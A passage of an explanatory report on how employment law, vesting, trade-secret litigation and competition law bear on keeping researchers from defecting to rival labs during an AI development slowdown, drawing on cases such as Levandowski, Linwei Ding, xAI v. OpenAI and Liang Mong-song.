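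Vesting is the schedule on which shares granted to an employee become theirs to keep. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. The company doesn't need to sue, because it just stops handing over shares. But a rival can offer her $2.5 million of its own shares to make up the loss, so vesting mostly raises the price of poaching her, which a lab with enough money will pay.

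Some contracts go further and let the company take back shares that have already vested, or make a leaver repay a signing bonus. Courts disagree about how far this can go. In two cases in 2024, the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, let companies withhold benefits from leavers who joined a competitor, without first asking whether the restriction was reasonable. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that an employer couldn't cancel a man's pension for going to work for a competitor, though it does allow employers to keep shares that haven't vested. Since January 2026, California has also required the repayment of a signing bonus to shrink in proportion to the time served, and employers can't tie it to more than two years' work.

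### California and the abandoned federal ban

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where non-competes for employees are void. The rule dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Its main exception is for people who sell a business. In 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or partial restraints, so a lab can't make a non-compete enforceable by keeping its duration short or limiting it to a few named competitors.

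Two laws that took effect in 2024 strengthened California's ban on non-competes. The clauses are now void in the state no matter where or when the employee signed them, and an employer that tries to enforce one there may have to pay the worker's damages and legal fees.

Courts outside California don't always defer to its ban on non-competes. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Boston betting company DraftKings, moved to California in 2024 to work for a competitor. A federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from similar work for a year, even in California. So a researcher who leaves a lab in another state can't count on escaping a non-compete by moving to San Francisco, though the former employer would have to get to a sympathetic court first.

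In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, voted to ban almost all non-competes, which would have brought the whole United States close to California's rule. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to issue it. In September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeals and opened a public inquiry into non-competes. Each state still sets its own law on them.

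### The United Kingdom and Google DeepMind

English courts presume that a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer shows it is reasonable. According to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026), the clause may go no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, customer relationships or, in some cases, a stable workforce. The law sets no maximum length, but courts accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. The employer doesn't have to pay the former employee during the restriction.

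This test may limit how long an AI company can restrict a researcher, but it may also help the company justify a non-compete. CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave* advises that judges are more likely to accept a short restriction than a long one in a fast-moving industry, and few industries move faster than AI. But Goodwin Procter's lawyers note that a court may allow a time-limited non-compete where secrets are hard to separate from a person's accumulated experience. This is true of a researcher who remembers which experiments failed, since she will still know not to repeat them after returning every file.

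According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, holds some AI researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months, and it reportedly keeps paying them in the meantime. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) cites a source who said John Jumper would probably not start work at Anthropic until 2027, at least six months after announcing his move.

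The clauses have not stopped people from leaving. Two of Jumper's former collaborators on protein folding, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were preparing to follow him to Anthropic within days. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), according to data from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). The figures don't show how many of them had signed a non-compete, or how many would have left without one.

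Delaying researchers' moves still helps a slowdown. In the earlier calculation, 20 researchers left a paused lab and made its rival about 9.5% faster. If each has to wait six months, the rival gains only about 4.8% in the first year, and if they wait a full year, it gains nothing until the second. Their knowledge also becomes outdated while they wait. But a long pause outlasts the delay, and the rival can then employ the researchers indefinitely.

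British employers may soon lose some of this power. In September 2026 a group of technology founders and investors wrote to the government asking it to curb non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. He said some businesses had "gone too far" (James, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*, 2026). He called his plan the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector" (Mishcon de Reya, *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses*, 2026). The Bosman ruling of 1995 let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee when their contracts ended.

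The autumn Budget repeated the promise, but at the end of November the government still planned more consultation and had put off the details until early 2027. There is good reason to doubt that it will follow through, because ministers began similar efforts in 2016 and 2020 but never passed a law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). The second effort led only to a 2023 announcement that non-competes would be limited to three months. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reports that financial and consulting firms are now lobbying for reform instead of abolition.

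The UK's competition authority, the CMA, prefers a ban on non-competes below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Frontier researchers earn far more than any likely threshold, so under that plan DeepMind could keep its non-competes but might have to shorten them. A complete ban would push employers towards other methods. Some lengthened their notice periods after the 2023 announcement, and the Department for Business and Trade expects that others would cancel deferred pay for anyone who joined a competitor or share less information among their own staff. Sharing less information might help a slowdown, because researchers who left would have less to pass on.

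Burnham's two positions are in some tension. He wants a global pact to keep AI under human control, but also a law that would make it easier for researchers to leave a lab that has slowed down for one that hasn't. Nothing in his announcement suggests he had AI slowdowns in mind.

### China's paid non-competes

China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty to keep secrets. The employer must pay the former employee monthly while the restriction lasts. Under Supreme People's Court rules, if the contract doesn't specify an amount, a former employee who has complied with the clause can claim 30% of their average monthly pay. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the former employee can ask a court to end the restriction. An employee who breaks a valid clause owes the penalty set in the contract,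 though a court can reduce an excessive one.

In September 2025 China's labour ministry published guidance meant to stop companies from imposing non-competes on ordinary workers. It recommends that companies pay departing employees at least half their former salary if the restriction lasts more than a year. The guidance has less force than the law, which still allows non-competes for employees such as senior AI researchers.

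| Place | Can a lab enforce a non-compete against a researcher? | Must it pay the leaver? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless the researcher sold a business | Does not arise | Strengthened in 2024 |
| Other US states | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Federal ban struck down in 2024 and abandoned in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if reasonable, but rarely for more than 12 months | No | Government has promised limits, with details due in early 2027 |
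| China | Yes, for up to two years | Yes | In force, with stricter guidance since 2025 |

An American lab that slows down therefore has less power to keep its researchers than a Chinese lab would. If both countries slowed down, a Chinese company could stop a senior researcher from joining a competitor for two years by paying her a fraction of her salary. A Californian company could offer her money to stay, but it couldn't stop her from leaving, even for a nearby employer.

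### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

A lab that can't stop people from leaving can still try to make leaving expensive. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, which many had thought was already theirs.

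Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel departing employees' equity or shut them out of share sales. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, so employees could sell them only in sales the company organised.

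Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It also dropped the terms from its exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI backed down because of the publicity, at a time when it was trying to recruit people who cared about safety. No court ruled on whether it could have cancelled the equity, so the episode set no legal precedent.

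The terms restricted only what former employees could say, so they would not have kept a researcher from joining a rival. But a lab that can cancel vested shares could also let researchers keep them only if they promise not to join a lab that hasn't slowed down. Most researchers would find that much harder to ignore than a non-compete, because the lab would already control the shares they stood to lose. Delaware courts might well allow such a condition, but California courts probably wouldn't.

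Google DeepMind had a similar but milder dispute in late 2026, when some of its British researchers found that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts, but left existing contracts unchanged. UK law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

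### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest. He left two months too early to receive any, and said that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

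Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned, whereas Coxon gave up shares he hadn't earned yet. Coxon says nobody threatened him or asked him to stay silent in return for the money. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so the decision didn't leave him without savings. He criticised OpenAI despite owning those shares, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

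Both men left because they thought their employers were moving too fast, and Coxon suggested that even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. Their cases are therefore indirect evidence about evasion. They show that some researchers will give up a great deal of money to act on a strong belief. A researcher who believes just as strongly that a pause is a mistake, or that a rival will build the technology more safely, might do the same.

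They also show that a researcher forfeits the same unvested shares whether she leaves to speed up a competitor or to warn the public. A lab that made leaving more expensive during a pause would keep some people from defecting, but it would also keep some of its critics quiet. The public may most need to hear from those critics while the lab is deciding whether its models are safe.

Competition for staff is weakening this penalty. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its six-month wait for new employees' first shares, according to The Wall Street Journal. Dropping the wait appeals to recruits but gives a lab less hold over them in their first months.

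### Michigan's accidental experiment

The effects of non-competes are hard to measure by comparing places that enforce them with places that don't, because those places differ in many other ways. California doesn't enforce them and its engineers are unusually mobile, but Silicon Valley could also explain that mobility. Michigan provided a better test by accident. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban along with a set of old antitrust laws it was replacing. Legislators seem not to have noticed, since their published analyses of the bill never mentioned non-competes. Employers could suddenly enforce the clauses, and no one had lobbied for the change or had time to prepare for it.

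Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to track inventors' job changes. A patent names the inventor and, usually, the company that owns it, so an inventor who patents for one company and later for another has probably changed jobs. The researchers compared Michigan's inventors before and after 1985 with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. They also accounted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy and might have affected hiring on its own.

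Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The fall was larger among inventors with company-specific skills and those who worked in narrow technical fields. Frontier AI researchers arguably belong to the second group, since few employers can use a specialist in training very large models, and nearly all of those employers compete with each other.

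Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage?* that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, more of its inventors left for states that didn't. The effect was strongest among inventors who worked with more colleagues and whose patents had more influence. So the clauses kept some people in their jobs but drove others out of the state, and the state tended to lose the people employers would most want to keep.

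Non-competes look less useful if a slowdown covers only some places. Suppose Britain slowed AI development and kept its non-competes while California continued at full speed. Fewer researchers would move between labs in London, but some of the best would have a new reason to move to San Francisco. If California slowed down and Britain didn't, non-competes wouldn't help the Californian labs keep their researchers.

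The comparison is limited because patent records miss people who change jobs without patenting anything afterwards, and because Michigan's inventors could move to California without a visa. Leaving Britain is harder, and few people would emigrate just to escape a six-month restriction, particularly a paid one. An 8% fall in mobility is also a small effect, which the rewards on offer to top AI researchers could outweigh. The finding about direction probably carries over better than the size of the effect, because people who can't take a job in one place look for somewhere they can, and frontier labs have offices in several countries.

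### A non-compete that applies only during a pause

A lab could write a non-compete clause that took effect only when the lab announced a pause. Anyone who left during the pause would receive full pay but could not do frontier capabilities work for a competitor that had not slowed down. They could still take a job in safety research, at a university or in another industry. The clause would end when the pause did, or after a fixed maximum period if that came first.

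Such a clause would be void in California, even if its purpose were good, because the courts there don't weigh a restraint on employees against the reasons for it. It would be enforceable only if the state legislature created an exception or Congress overrode state law.

An English court might enforce such a clause, but probably not for the lab's intended purpose of keeping the world safe from a rival's model. Judges protect an employer's own interests, and that isn't obviously one of them. The lab would have to argue that it was protecting confidential information, which is a familiar argument and probably a true one. The clause would also need a maximum length, because English judges ask whether it was reasonable when the employee signed it, and nobody can show that in advance for a pause of unknown duration. Six months on full pay might well be accepted, but three years almost certainly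 wouldn't be.

In England, a lab that commits a serious breach of a researcher's contract can lose the right to enforce her non-compete. Some skilled employees have a right to be given work as well as pay, so a researcher left idle for months might argue that the lab broke the contract first. Giving her a serious job in safety would be kinder and legally safer. The clause would fit most easily into Chinese law, which already requires employers to pay workers during a non-compete and limits the restriction to two years.

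Workers have good reasons to object even if the clause is legal. They didn't choose the pause, and some will think it wrong. A non-compete would add to the harm the pause has already done them by stopping them from doing the work they know best while their skills are most valuable. Even full salary wouldn't make up for the shares they could have earned elsewhere, which for a top researcher may be worth far more than the salary.

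Non-competes also hurt people who never try to leave. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2021 study in which stronger enforcement cut employees' earnings by as much as 4%, since employers have less need to give raises to people who can't easily quit. In a separate study of engineers, Marx found that some who had signed non-competes left their technical field to avoid a lawsuit. A slowdown's supporters may not mind if a capabilities researcher changes field for a year, but she may never catch up when she returns. She would bear that setback alone, even though everyone shares the benefit of the slowdown.

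The arguments for the clause are consent and compensation. A recruit who knows about it from the start can ask for more money or work elsewhere, and a lab that pays leavers in full takes on most of the cost itself. Paying 20 leavers $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which a company that spends billions on computing could easily afford. Consent is a weaker justification if every frontier lab uses the same clause, because a researcher who dislikes it can't avoid it by joining another one.

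Ordinary garden leave would achieve much of this with less legal risk in Britain, because courts there are already familiar with it and the contract would not have to define a pause. Its weakness is that every researcher who resigned would face a long wait, even if no lab had slowed down. The founders complained to the British government about such waits.

A clause that applies only during a pause avoids that problem, but its effect depends on who decides when a pause has begun. If the lab decides, it can announce a small pause in the name of safety whenever a competitor starts recruiting its staff. A regulator or an outside evaluator should have to confirm that the pause is real, and researchers should be free to leave as soon as the lab resumes the work it claims to have stopped.

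## Trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions

A lab in California can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, but it can sue her if she takes its trade secrets with her. A trade secret is information that has value because outsiders don't generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At a frontier lab, trade secrets could include source code, the settings of a large training run or the design of a data centre.

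Trade-secret lawsuits are becoming more common. Owners filed 1,552 cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. *New Tech, Diluted Noncompetes Drive Up Trade Secret Cases* (Weld, 2026) reports that experts attribute the increase partly to employers finding non-competes harder to enforce. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that lawyers also attribute it to AI companies having few other ways to protect their technology.

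### What an owner must prove

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, an owner must show that the information is a trade secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means. Improper means include theft and breaking a promise of confidentiality, but a rival that develops a slowed lab's technique independently does not violate the Act.

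A trade-secret owner who wins a lawsuit can get damages for its losses and for the other side's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison per count, or 15 if the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

The remedy that matters most to a slowdown is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, because a judge can grant a temporary one within days. But under the Act, a court can't simply forbid someone to take a job. It can put conditions on her work there only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because she knows them.

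Proving that a rival used a secret is particularly hard in AI. When a salesman leaves with a customer list, the customers start getting calls from his new employer. A stolen training method leaves no such trace, since even a model's developers can't fully explain where its abilities came from.

Beck Reed Riden suggests relying on circumstantial evidence, such as implausibly fast progress. In 2019 this worked for WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive had founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. A federal judge in California found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction. The inference is weaker against a frontier lab, which constantly releases new capabilities without using anyone else's secrets. If most labs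 had slowed down, though, a sudden jump in one lab's capabilities would be easier to notice.

### General skill and "inevitable disclosure"

An employer doesn't own the skills its staff have learned. A researcher who has trained large models for five years may take that skill anywhere, but not the unpublished details of her old lab's largest run, even if she has only memorised them. Washington State's Supreme Court held in 1999 that someone who memorises a confidential client list has no more right to use it than someone who copies it. English courts also distinguish secrets from skill, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

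In practice, trade secrets and employees' own knowledge are hard to tell apart. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California appeal court ruled for Apple, the new employer, and held that suing people for using their own knowledge would amount to imposing a non-compete on them after the fact.

Trade-secret claims are especially hard to prove when the secret is knowledge of what doesn't work. The official commentary on the model law that most states have adopted says that the results of expensive failed research can be a trade secret. But a lab that sued over them would have to prove that its rival skipped an experiment because a recruit advised against it, and if the recruit gave that advice in conversation, there would be no file for an investigator to find.

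Some courts have gotten around this difficulty by accepting a theory called inevitable disclosure, that a new job can be so similar to the old one that the employee couldn't help using her former employer's secrets. In the best-known example, from 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order keeping a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. He hadn't signed a non-compete, and PepsiCo didn't have to prove that he had taken any documents.

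Inevitable disclosure would suit a slowed lab well because it covers knowledge that a researcher can't leave behind. But California's courts reject it, so labs can't use it in the state where most frontier researchers would need to be stopped. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeal court reasoned that the theory would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes, which the state forbids. Maryland's highest court also rejected it in 2004.

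### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 of its files in December 2015. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto in August 2016 and put him in charge of its own self-driving work. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017.

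That May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to take Levandowski off all work on lidar, the laser sensor at the centre of the case, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Uber fired Levandowski before the end of the month, so the suit undid the hire, but only after he had been there nine months. Waymo settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, for Uber shares worth about $245 million and a promise that Uber wouldn't use Waymo's confidential information. Uber kept developing self-driving cars, and Waymo, as a shareholder, now stood to gain if Uber did well.

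Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison but let him delay serving it until the pandemic had eased, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. Arbitrators had also ordered him to pay Google $179 million for unfair competition and breach of contract, and he filed for bankruptcy. By the end of 2018 he was already running another self-driving company, Pronto.

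### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Levandowski moved between neighbouring companies, whereas Linwei Ding was planning to build up a company in China. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The files covered Google's chip designs and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model.

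The Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another start-up, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While promoting the company in China, he had an intern scan his badge at Google so he would seem to be at work.

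The FBI arrested him in March 2024, about two months after he left Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which together carried a maximum of 175 years in prison.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months for the thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret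 AI chip technology*.

In October, the US government then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions don't require a jury trial, and they can affect firms with no presence in California. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

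The arrest probably disrupted his plans more than the sentence, which came two and a half years later. But he was an unusually easy target for prosecutors. They would have had very little to charge if a more careful engineer had copied nothing and relied on memory of how Google's clusters worked.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI sued both a departing engineer, Xuechen Li, and OpenAI, which had recruited him. OpenAI offered Li a job in July 2025, and he accepted within days. xAI accused him of uploading its entire code base to a personal account.

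The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 2 September, required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for a forensic search. It also barred him from having any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

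This restriction was close to a temporary non-compete, in a state that bans non-competes. It would end only when xAI was satisfied or the order expired five weeks later. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li also had to worry about a criminal investigation, and his lawyer warned that complying with parts of the order could incriminate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Both xAI's suit against him and the FBI's investigation were still open in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

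xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025 over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and accused Li and one other of taking source code. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to the departures but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

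xAI tried again in March. This time it alleged that Li had revealed some of the training techniques behind its Grok 4 model in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters and engineers. In June Lin dismissed the case for good, saying that a further attempt would be "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI had only received what he volunteered, and the law requires the new employer to do something more active than that. She also held that asking a recruit about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported.

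A lab can still do a lot of poaching lawfully. It can hire eight people from one competitor in a summer and question them about their projects, as long as it doesn't ask for confidential material or use any that they bring.

xAI's early success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI, as Beck Reed Riden points out. Because Li never started work there, xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used what he took. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal against the dismissal, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

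### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, for nearly 20 years and helped develop its version of FinFET, a transistor design that let chipmakers keep shrinking chips. He left in 2009 after the company passed him over for promotion, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. He then taught at a South Korean university whose main backer was Samsung, one of TSMC's main competitors. His non-compete expired in February 2011, and that July he joined Samsung as a chief technology officer.

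TSMC asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court for three orders against Liang, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The court barred him from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets and from telling Samsung about TSMC's research staff, information that could help Samsung decide whom to poach next. It refused the third request, to bar him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, because his non-compete had already expired.

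In May 2014, appeal judges also granted the third order, citing the university's links to Samsung. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015. According to TIPLO, a Taiwanese law firm, no court there had previously kept a former executive away from a competitor after his non-compete ran out.

By the time of the 2014 order, Liang had been at Samsung for nearly three years. Samsung went on to mass-produce FinFET chips before TSMC did. The work ban lasted about 19 months and applied only to Samsung, so it did not stop him from becoming co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in October 2017. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was making far more advanced 7-nanometre ones by 2022, despite American limits on the equipment it could buy.

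Samsung and SMIC each had thousands of other engineers, and SMIC had generous state support, so Liang can't be credited with all of this. But his case is probably the nearest precedent for what supporters of a slowdown fear. He brought rare experience to two of his old employer's competitors, and the courts only interrupted his work, well after Samsung had begun to benefit.

### What a slowed lab can't sue over

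Trade-secret law protects the owner of the secret, not the public's interest in slower AI progress. A judge deciding whether a researcher may start work at a rival would not consider whether the move makes a dangerous model more likely.

As with employment contracts, other slowed labs can't sue if the secret's owner chooses not to, unless the departing researchers also have those labs' secrets. The owner can settle, as Waymo did, or license its technique to the lab that hasn't slowed down. Prosecutors can act without the owner's permission, but they would struggle to prove theft without its help.

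A slowed lab might well prefer not to sue. To sue, it would have to identify its secrets precisely enough for the rival to answer the claim, which is unappealing if the lab paused because one of its methods turned out to be dangerous. Courts can keep the details from the public, but the rival's lawyers and experts would still need to see some of them. Suing former colleagues may also upset the researchers the lab is trying to keep through the pause.

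A lab can't sue a researcher for using her good judgement about which experiments to run, even though that judgement may be what her new employer most wants.

### Suing to delay a hire

A lab may reply that it doesn't need to win. Li lost his place at OpenAI within weeks, before any trial could establish what he had done. The possibility of such an order may also deter recruiters. Mondaq's *Tools Of The Trade (Secrets)* describes targeted trade-secret relief as a way to get an "effective non-compete" where an actual one isn't available.

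Lawsuits are expensive for the new employer, too. OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, which it said was only part of what it had spent. To recover fees, a winning defendant generally has to show both that the claim was baseless and that the other side acted in bad faith. At the end of September the court refused, because xAI's claims had been inadequate but not baseless (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). A slowed lab with some evidence of theft could therefore sue partly to hold back a rival, with little risk of paying the rival's legal fees. OpenAI can easily absorb a million dollars, but a start-up founded by researchers who had left a paused lab might not be able to.

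OpenAI says Apple already uses lawsuits this way. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, alleging among other things that OpenAI had told job candidates to bring actual Apple parts to interviews. OpenAI countersued in November and accused Apple of trying to intimidate staff who might leave. It said 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). It also claims that Apple encourages employees to keep work data on personal devices, and that this gives Apple grounds to sue them later (Weld, *OpenAI Says Apple Uses Suits To Curb Employee Movement*, 2026).

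Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. The dispute concerns consumer devices, but a frontier lab could use the same tactics. It is hard to judge from the 400 departures how well these tactics deter people from leaving, because many of the departures presumably came before Apple sued.

The reply is right about people who take files, at least if the lab acts quickly. Li had not yet started at OpenAI when the court intervened, whereas Levandowski had been at Uber for nine months. Most of a recruit's private knowledge could reach the new employer in nine months. A lab planning a pause should keep good records of who can see its most sensitive work, check for unusual downloads when people resign, and be ready to go to court within days. These steps could delay a recruit who carelessly took files by weeks or months, but they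 would do little to delay someone who took nothing, because the lab would have no evidence to support a court order.

Using lawsuits as a delaying tactic would also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. An employee who forgot about some work files on an old laptop has reason to fear a lawsuit even if she never meant to use them. A lab could also threaten to sue a former employee who criticises its safety practices, claiming that she revealed something confidential. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist, or warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

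## Agreements between labs, and the competition law that limits them

Employment contracts and trade-secret suits can delay a researcher who leaves, but they don't slow the lab she joins. If frontier labs agreed to slow down together and to punish any lab that broke the agreement, she would have fewer fast-moving labs to join. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and it also restricts agreements not to hire each other's staff.

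### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not propose halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His first step is for each frontier lab to give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan report that these agreements could range from a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons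 to a full pause.

The second step is a pacing agreement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, labs could set checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went any further. They could also limit training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, and the use of AI to improve AI.

None of these limits concerns staff. The three steps, as Amodei lists them, also include no rule on hiring and no penalty for a lab that breaks its commitments. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

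Amodei sees recruitment as a way to influence other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works only while enough sought-after researchers prefer a careful employer. In a long slowdown, researchers who wanted to work faster could put the opposite pressure on Anthropic by leaving.

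### What other labs agreed to

Altman endorsed the plan and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases is a much weaker commitment than slowing research, because a lab that delays only its releases can keep its researchers working at full speed. It would therefore remain attractive to people leaving a lab that had slowed its research. Hassabis also endorsed a version of the proposal, as Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

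Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the call without endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. A pact without Meta would leave out the company whose recruiting alarmed OpenAI in 2025.

Others objected to any pact. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel.

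By early December the labs had announced no pacing agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held talks in the autumn, but these seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a wider slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The White House accord of 29 September calls for each of its six signatories to monitor its models, set up an internal team to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge, but it does not limit how fast a company may advance. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord's 308 words name no auditors, set no deadlines and provide no consequences for a company that ignores the terms.

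### Two tests for agreements between rivals

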